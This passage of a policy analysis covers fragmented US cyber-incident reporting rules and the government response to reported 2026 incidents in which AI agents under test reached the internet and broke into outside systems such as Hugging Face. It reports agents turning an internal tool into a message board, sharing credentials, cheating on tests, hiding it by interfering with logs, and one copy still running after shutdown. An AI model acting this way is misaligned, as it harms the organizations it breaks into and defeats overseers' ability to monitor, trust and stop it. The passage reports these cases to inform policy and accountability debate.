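| State officials and residents whose data the intruders took | Often 30 to 60 days | Usually on discovery |

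The same company would have sent CISA two reports under two definitions. Its lawyers would have been deciding what was "material" while its engineers were still trying to find out what the intruders had reached. The reports also have conflicting purposes, since reports to CISA are confidential to encourage candor, while the SEC filing is public because investors need it. The intruders can read the SEC filing too. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

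The council recommended a common definition, a common form and a standard 72-hour deadline, but it could not impose them. Under CIRCIA, a company that has filed a similar report with another agency can skip reporting to CISA, but only if that agency has signed an agreement with CISA. In 2024, Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford proposed a bill to have the National Cyber Director lead a committee to align the rules, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

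*CIRCIA Harmonization*, a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber about a GAO panel in autumn 2026, describes utilities that still owe several federal agencies a report on the same incident. A coming rule will also require contractors that handle sensitive government information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026). The White House's new AI task force, which has no member from CISA, is working on reporting standards for AI developers, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

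### The record up to December 2026

CISA proposed its reporting rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and a shutdown of its parent department disrupted its schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In July 2026 CISA expected to finish by September, but it did not send the rule to the White House for review until October 1. The review was still under way on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than five years after Colonial, most companies that run essential services still don't have to report attacks to CISA.

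National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told Federal News Network (2026) that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements. Companies cannot judge how well it fits until they see the text.

The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted less than three years. On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. By contrast, a cabinet secretary cannot dismiss the members of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, because Congress established it by statute. Congress also gave it subpoena power.

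CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 at the end. The agency had been in political trouble since November 2020, when Trump fired its first director for saying the election had been secure. Republicans also accused it of pressing social media companies to remove posts. In January 2026 congressional appropriators proposed $2.6 billion for the agency and attached directives on staffing levels, according to CyberScoop. By September it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, Geller reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share information about threats, told Roll Call that he was seeing fewer alerts from CISA (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

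The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share details of threats with the government or one another. It was set to expire after ten years and lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again on January 30, 2026, and revived it four days later (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). In September 2026 Congress extended it to December 11, but as of November 23 no long-term renewal had been agreed (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

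Both parties want a long renewal of the information sharing law, as do the administration's cyber officials and 35 business groups. The House version of the annual defense bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The obstacle is Paul, the chair of the Senate committee in charge, who wants to ban officials from pressing social media companies to suppress speech. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul confuses the law with an agency that has the same initials.

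After the Patriot Act, sunset clauses eventually let opponents of a surveillance power end it. Here a sunset clause lets one senator hold up the renewal of a popular law over a different dispute. Cihon and colleagues recommended such clauses to make revision easier, but each short extension has left the 2015 text unchanged. Daniel wants Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies an AI model by training another on its answers, and he has been waiting for a renewal long enough to allow that work.

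The lapses seem to have done little practical damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that companies already sharing information had mostly continued, though the uncertainty may have kept new ones from starting.

### Why nobody merged the layers

Political scientists call this pattern of adding new rules alongside old ones layering. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen expect it where defenders of the old rules are strong enough to keep them but not to stop additions. American cybersecurity fits this description. Merging the reporting rules would have taken power from the SEC, the bank regulators or the Pentagon, each backed by a congressional committee, while a new rule at TSA or CISA took nothing from them. The commission that proposed the National Cyber Director also asked each house of Congress to create a single cybersecurity committee, and neither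 did.

The attacks also exposed different weaknesses. SolarWinds involved software that the government buys, so the government responded through its contracts. The response to Colonial came from the agency that already had authority over pipelines. Neither attack alone gave much reason to redesign the whole system, and the pressure faded quickly once fuel was flowing again. Proposals to simplify the system then added new bodies, including the council that counted the rules.

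Britain's experience suggests that a merger does not require a shock as large as September 11. It combined several existing units into the National Cyber Security Centre in October 2016, seven months before WannaCry, without any disaster to prompt it. A British government with a parliamentary majority can reorganize its departments largely as it likes, whereas an American president needs the support of committee chairmen in Congress. According to Chatham House, Britain further centralized its response to cyber crises after WannaCry, which changed almost nothing in Washington. But Britain suffered far more from the attack than the United States did, so its institutions may not be the only reason it responded differently.

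WannaCry led to very little international action. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. That explanation is incomplete, because a United Nations group of government experts was already discussing rules for cyberspace. The group broke up a month after the attack because its members could not agree on how international law applied.

### The case for rules by sector

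Some of this fragmentation is defensible. A hospital cannot switch off its equipment the way a pipeline company can, and a regulator that knows the equipment writes better rules. TSA wrote its second directive in a hurry and with little pipeline expertise, and the rules were worse for it. Sector regulators can also penalize companies, while CISA mostly has to persuade them. The body that enforces cybersecurity standards for the electric grid, for example, fined one utility $10 million in 2019.

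Authority spread across several agencies is also harder to disable. CISA lost nearly a third of its staff in a year, but the bank regulators' 36-hour reporting rule didn't depend on CISA. If Congress had put everything in one agency, the 2025 cuts would have weakened the whole system. Even Britain centralized only the expertise, and separate regulators for energy, health, transport and other sectors still handle its rules on reporting attacks.

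The case for sector rules is weakest where the regulator has too little power. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. Sector rules also miss products that every sector uses. Banks, hospitals and federal departments could all run SolarWinds' software, but no regulator was responsible for the company.

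AI models have the same problem. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). CISA already leads eight of the 16 sectors the government now recognizes. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a turf war.

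## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the White House response

In October 2026, President Trump named the director of national intelligence as the federal lead for AI. The appointment followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction, broke into other organizations' computers while the companies that built them were running tests. In the best-known case, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use to share AI models. Trump moved most of the administration's AI work into one task force but left the companies to write their own safety rules. His officials disagree about how much further to go.

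### Sixty-four days at OpenAI

OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills in an internal research environment. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what followed, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures, in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Let it continue |
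| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. About 1,200 of them had turned an internal tool into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials | Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert showed that somebody had taken administrator control of the same tool | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
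| July 10 to 13 | 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, where they extracted files and exposed credentials | Nothing until another alert on July 19 |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved | Shut down the research models on July 23 and stopped training on July 25 |
| July 29 | Staff found a last copy of a model still running | Ended the experiment |

Hugging Face made the breach public on July 16, four days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it.

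Other companies then reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Meta reported an incident in August. In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

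Many of these disclosures came weeks or months after the event, and Constantin notes that some companies disclosed intrusions only after independent researchers had found them. Researchers and companies have since disclosed at least a dozen more incidents involving OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since a company that is slow to notice its own agents' intrusions will also be slow to report them.

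### Did the agents escape?

Most accounts say the agents escaped. Companies call them rogue or misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. There is evidence for this. As far as anyone has reported, nobody told OpenAI's agents to turn a storage tool into a message board or to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic judged its four cases misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

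Nguyen and colleagues think this account excuses managers. OpenAI's decision makers set the agents' goals and limits, deliberately loosened the rules for some of the work, and restarted the tests three days before the breach began. The four writers see no evidence that anyone had lost the ability to control the agents. They would treat the case as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defense. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms. OpenAI denies that it fired them for that reason, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

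Both readings can be true, just as faulty equipment and bad management both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The timeline at OpenAI strongly supports the charge of bad management, because staff had three opportunities to stop before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it also raises doubts about control in general. Switching off one agent is easy, but foreseeing every route that 1,200 of them might find is much harder, and OpenAI took nine days after confirming its involvement to find the last running copy.

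The two sides disagree on the point with the least outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published a report on the incident. They acknowledged that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise had gone, or how good OpenAI's investigation was.

The choice between the readings also affects who should be in charge. If the systems escaped control, the government needs people who can test models, few of whom work outside the AI companies and the intelligence agencies. If managers were careless, consumer regulators, state attorneys general and courts can act under existing laws. Nguyen and Meyer were both chief technologists at federal consumer protection agencies, which may explain why they find the second reading more natural.

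### The reviews that already existed

The government could already examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but only with the companies' consent. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a new testing center in the Commerce Department, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

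On June 2, 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a scheme in which developers could let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified. Under its terms, this part of the order does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for AI models.

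The Commerce Department was only one of several bodies that the three agencies had to consult. Yet in October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is unclear how these reviews fit with the scheme in the June order.

Neither would have helped much with OpenAI's agents. Pre-release review covers models that a company is about to make available to others, but the models that entered Hugging Face were still in an internal experiment. The June order gave officials no say in how a company runs its own tests. It did tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that section was plainly aimed at criminals.

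### The Accord

On September 29, 75 days after Hugging Face's announcement, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Trump's order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), issued the same day, requires federal agencies to use the term.

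The signers accepted four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, and should make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should then assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the signers acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

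Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

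The Accord addresses the actual failure better than the June order does because it covers training and testing as well as release. In Birkland's terms, there was some policy learning but almost no policy change.

INPO is the obvious model for companies policing one another, and the Accord falls well short of it. INPO grades every nuclear plant itself. Under the Accord, each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, and nobody has promised to compare the results. The regular meetings could grow into something stronger, but the AI companies, unlike the utilities of 1979, compete for customers.

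Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the new task force, told Curi he thinks self-policing will work because outside audits and direct reports to boards have securities law implications severe enough to rival traditional regulation. Other officials share this view. They presumably reason that a director who receives a written warning can no longer plead ignorance, and that a company that assures investors its controls work can be sued if its auditor found otherwise.

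The threat of shareholder lawsuits puts real pressure on publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. It puts less pressure on OpenAI, whose chief executive said on the day of the signing that the company would delay selling shares to the public. These lawsuits also protect shareholders rather than the other organizations that were the victims of the summer's intrusions, and shareholders have little to sue over if an intrusion costs them nothing.

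### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton, as director of national intelligence, holds the coordinating post that Congress created after the September 11 attacks. The four leaders report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members. The group must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

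The task force took its first action five days later, before it had a charter. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. The next day, the task force declared that AI companies must report such incidents and fix them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the move a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

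The amount of damage was again a poor guide to the response. Twenty fake visa applications, which harmed nobody, led to a reporting demand in a day, whereas the theft of files from Hugging Face had led to a voluntary pledge after eleven weeks. One reason for the difference is probably that the government itself was the target this time. Another is that there was now a group of officials whose job was to respond, and who had not yet done anything.

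The group held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The White House said the group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

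The leaders also divided the work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system for laboratories to report breaches and hacks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on November 12. The members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. They cannot settle that alone, because protection from lawsuits generally requires a statute. The 2015 law that covers sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December unless Congress renewed it.

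On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the Accord's promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, which is softer than the wording for the other promises.

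### What is binding

| Measure | Who has to act | By when | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to powerful models | Developers, if they choose | Before release | None |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Federal agencies | Since September 29 | The president can discipline officials |
| Reporting and fixing of incidents | All AI companies | Since October 9 | None stated |
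| Safety team, outside auditor and plan for technical controls | The six signers | December 31, 2026 | None |
| Minimum internal standards | The six signers | January 31, 2027 | None |
| Board committee meeting on compliance | The six signers | January 31, 2027, as an aim | None |

The reporting demand is the hardest of these to classify. The task force called it a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A task force cannot normally create a legal duty for private companies by issuing a statement. Congress had to pass CIRCIA to make operators of essential services report cyberattacks, and even that duty has not yet taken effect.

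The companies may comply anyway. They want government contracts, permits for data centers and the president's goodwill, and few would like to explain later why they kept an intrusion secret. Pressure like this can work quickly, but it depends on how much the president cares, and a later president could drop it in a day. Companies also can't know exactly what they must report, or challenge the demand in court as the ship owners challenged the drilling suspension in 2010.

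### One roof

Curi writes that the task force brings the administration's scattered AI work "under one roof," which is a kind of centralization. Before October, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, Commerce and several White House offices each handled part of AI policy, and no single official was responsible for coordinating them. Clayton now has that job, along with a deadline for working out what the government should do about AI. AI companies also have one place to report to.

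But little power has moved. The task force resembles Tom Ridge's Office of Homeland Security, which could advise agencies but not direct them. Its four leaders all have other full-time jobs. Curi reports that Clayton is expected to bring cohesion to the group, as he does with the intelligence agencies. But directors of the intelligence office he leads have had little power over the agencies they coordinate.

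The clearest gap in the task force is the absence of CISA. In June Trump made the agency one of the three in charge of early access to models, but in October he gave it no seat on the task force. There is a case for leaving it out, since it is short of staff, Republicans distrust it, and Cairncross's office can speak for the government on cybersecurity. But the November meeting was about how operators of critical infrastructure should report attacks, a job Congress gave to CISA in 2022. The task force cannot take away CISA's legal power to collect those reports, so a bank that suffers an AI-powered attack could have to file one more report.

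Ferguson's place is also awkward, because his commission is one of several bodies investigating the Hugging Face breach. A company that reports an incident to the task force is also telling one of the task force's leaders, who may want to sue the company. CISA's reporting system promises companies confidentiality to avoid this problem.

### The testing center and the White House

CAISSI is the only federal body whose main job is to test the safety of AI models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute in the Commerce Department has been acting director since. By August CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

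In November the Associated Press said, in an article carried by ABC News, that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement to the AP on condition of anonymity, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Critics worry that the president's staff could alter or mute findings that embarrass AI companies, including findings on biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions.

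Others think the arrangement could help the center. It has no permanent head and a tiny budget, so it has little influence from inside the Commerce Department, and being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The critics have the better evidence, though some of it also counts against leaving CAISSI in the Commerce Department. Its reports stopped before the new arrangement became known, and its director lost his job in April, so being in the department was not protecting it. The promised new money is still only a hope, and Congress would have to approve most of it. The greater danger is that CAISSI no longer publishes its results. In 2020 the FDA was hard to overrule because it had published its standard for vaccines, while the CDC lost control of what it told the public. CAISSI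 is now closer to the CDC's position. If it published its results again, reporting to the White House would matter much less.

CAISI also has less authority to defend than a regulator would. Federal car-safety staff, for example, crash-test cars, publish the results and set national safety standards for manufacturers. CAISI examines only the models that companies agree to show it and cannot keep any of them off the market.

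### Two camps and a possible division

Members of the administration want different things from the task force. In Curi's account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that slows the development of new models or makes it harder for companies to compete. Michael is also building the system for reporting incidents, which may be consistent with his wariness because early warnings are useful to the Pentagon and need not slow anyone down. But he has little reason to design a system that leads to inspections or penalties.

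't Hart and colleagues expected this kind of rivalry when a crisis leaves people time to argue. Kupor told Curi that "people have different views and that's totally fine", and that everyone agrees with the president that America must win.

Kupor opposes writing rules into law now because he thinks they could be obsolete almost immediately. The ten-mile emergency zone around nuclear plants, which outlasted its rationale by decades, is a good argument for his position. But Congress can give an agency the power to demand information or stop a test without writing the technical details into the law. For example, the FDA drafted its standard for COVID-19 vaccines in a few weeks under its long-standing authority over medicines.

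He also suggested that the task force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies, though he said it was too early to know. He is starting by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, most of which already have their own regulators. Those regulators know their industries, so a bank examiner is probably the right person to judge how a bank uses AI. But none of them would have been responsible for OpenAI's experiment, which took place in a laboratory before any customers used the models.

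## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: Congress, states, courts and other countries

The White House task force answers to the president, but most of the other bodies dealing with the AI agent intrusions do not. By early December 2026, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of at least four states had opened investigations, and two campaign groups had sued. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both. Congress had held hearings but passed no law.

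### Hearings and draft bills

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, runs the Senate inquiry from a subcommittee that also handles disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. No committee has sole charge of AI, so an interested chairman of almost any committee or subcommittee can start an investigation. Hawley held a hearing on September 30, the day after six companies signed the White House Accord. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear.

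Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. He said the agents worked out how to cheat on the tests and then spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs, and that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this effort. If so, investigators who rely on a company's own logs may be reading records that the agents altered. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

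Hawley wants AI companies to pay for whatever damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might already cover some of it. He also asked Congress to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless.

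Senators disagreed more about slowing AI down. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy, given how severely it restricts the internet.

Two weeks later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for more centralization than it had offered. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), they want CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to lead the writing of national safety standards. Those standards would cover the environments in which companies train and test models, where the summer's failures occurred. The senators also want national laboratories,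 universities and independent firms to test models. Companies now choose their own testers. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation, and nondisclosure agreements limit what its researchers can say about parts of their work.

On December 2 the House held its own hearing, led by two subcommittees, one for cybersecurity and one for economic and regulatory affairs (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Democrats won control of the House in November and take over in January. They have promised to investigate the AI companies and write new rules on security and reporting (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

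The nearest thing to a bill is an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy introduced in November. The act would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to disclose how far they let AI do research and development on its own. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, which the Accord lacks.

Republicans at the December hearing argued that the government should use the laws it has. Representative Eric Burlison wanted to find out where those laws fall short before considering new ones. He also warned that a regulation can take two or three years to write, and the technology will have changed by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation of technology, urged the FTC to act more aggressively. He said the breach at Hugging Face and others like it "trace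 back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose political sympathies are very different, take nearly the same position. Both would hold managers responsible under ordinary law. But relying on existing law works only if someone enforces it, and two of the laws that supporters mention most, the FTC Act and the federal computer-crime statute, have serious weaknesses here.

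To pass a law, House Democrats would need the Senate and either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and Trump prefers that companies police themselves. From January, Democrats can issue subpoenas without anyone's consent, and Altman will find a subpoena harder to decline than an invitation. Investigation is therefore the more dependable of their two promises.

### States that want federal help

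State attorneys general from both parties are investigating the Hugging Face breach. Nguyen and colleagues list separate inquiries by California's Democratic attorney general and the Republican attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. California has served a subpoena. Alabama and Montana announced their investigations as responses to a data breach, a kind of case that states have pursued against careless companies for about twenty years.

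On September 24, attorneys general also asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols". ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) counts 23 states but lists signers from 24, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The attorneys general wrote that they were already working to hold AI companies accountable under state law, but that only federal oversight could prevent future disasters. They asked for federal supervision of safety testing and for international cooperation on the pace of AI development.

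The 23 states asked the federal government to take on more responsibility, although states have usually defended their powers after a disaster, as the governors did over command of troops after Hurricane Katrina. They probably did so because a state has little to gain from handling this problem itself. A model trained in California can break into a computer in any other state, and few states employ anyone who could examine such a model.

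But the attorneys general did not offer to give up their states' own laws. The signers included those of California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, whose legislatures have all passed AI bills.

The governors' position is similar. On November 22 the National Governors Association published six principles drawn up by a bipartisan group led by the governors of Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a division of labor in which Washington handles national and international risks from AI development, while states govern how people and organizations use AI. The governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models and a duty to report serious incidents. They also asked Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

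Some states had written rules for frontier models before the intrusions. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to have plans for preventing a catastrophe. In June 2026 Illinois lawmakers, almost unanimously, sent their governor a bill requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Three months later the Accord's signers also promised outside audits, which in Kingdon's terms were a solution already in circulation when the problem arose.

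Still, these laws fit the summer's events poorly. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring may also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. Lawyers could argue over whether the deception clause applies, since the agents were being tested on hacking skills, not honesty.

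### Preemption without a statute

Months before the intrusions, the administration had tried to stop states from regulating AI. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces a year of executive branch attempts to block state rules, none of which has the force of a statute.

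| Date | Step | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatens some of their broadband money | None directly, but it exposes states to lawsuits and lost grants |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
| June 2026 | A House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years | None, as a draft |
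| July 1, 2026 | The FTC proposes a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | None yet, and courts would not have to follow it |
| 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties for AI developers in three areas | None unless Congress passes it |

Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued at each step that the president cannot erase state laws by order. He is generally right, because federal law overrides state law through the Constitution, acts of Congress and rules that agencies make under those acts. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with an existing federal one. The FTC's proposed statement relies on this theory, using Colorado's AI law as its example.

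Lawsuits can help change a state's AI law even before a court rules. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, with no ruling yet, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not fully explain the change, since the legislature had already postponed the original law once under pressure from business.

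The order seems to have discouraged few lawmakers elsewhere. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans.

The June House draft would also have extended the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This would have attached a popular renewal to a disputed preemption clause. Members of both parties attacked a bipartisan House draft that month.

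The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases. The restriction is narrow, but it covers exactly the areas that California, New York and Illinois chose to regulate.

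On November 19 Trahan proposed a different version. The original bill would bar states from requiring more of developers than federal law does. Trahan's "floor preemption" would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force.

There is a reasonable case for a federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules. A company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so without a ceiling the strictest state would in practice set the rule for the whole country, and people in other states would have no vote on it. Complying with rules that differ in detail is also expensive, as the 45 federal rules on reporting cyberattacks show. A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, protects people better if the federal rule turns out to be weak or out of date, and it lets states respond to a new kind of failure while Congress is still debating.

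Under a federal floor, it can be hard to decide which law is stronger. Suppose federal law required a confidential report within three days and a state required a public one within fifteen. Officials would learn of an incident sooner under the federal law, but victims would be informed only under the state law. A company would have to comply with both until a court decided, which could take years.

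### The FTC chairman's two jobs

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The New York Post, which broke the story, said the investigation had been under way for months (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). The confirmation came one day after the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By October 15 the commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

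Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC, which has legal powers the task force lacks. As Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the task force has no statutory authority, whereas Congress has empowered the FTC to subpoena companies and take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

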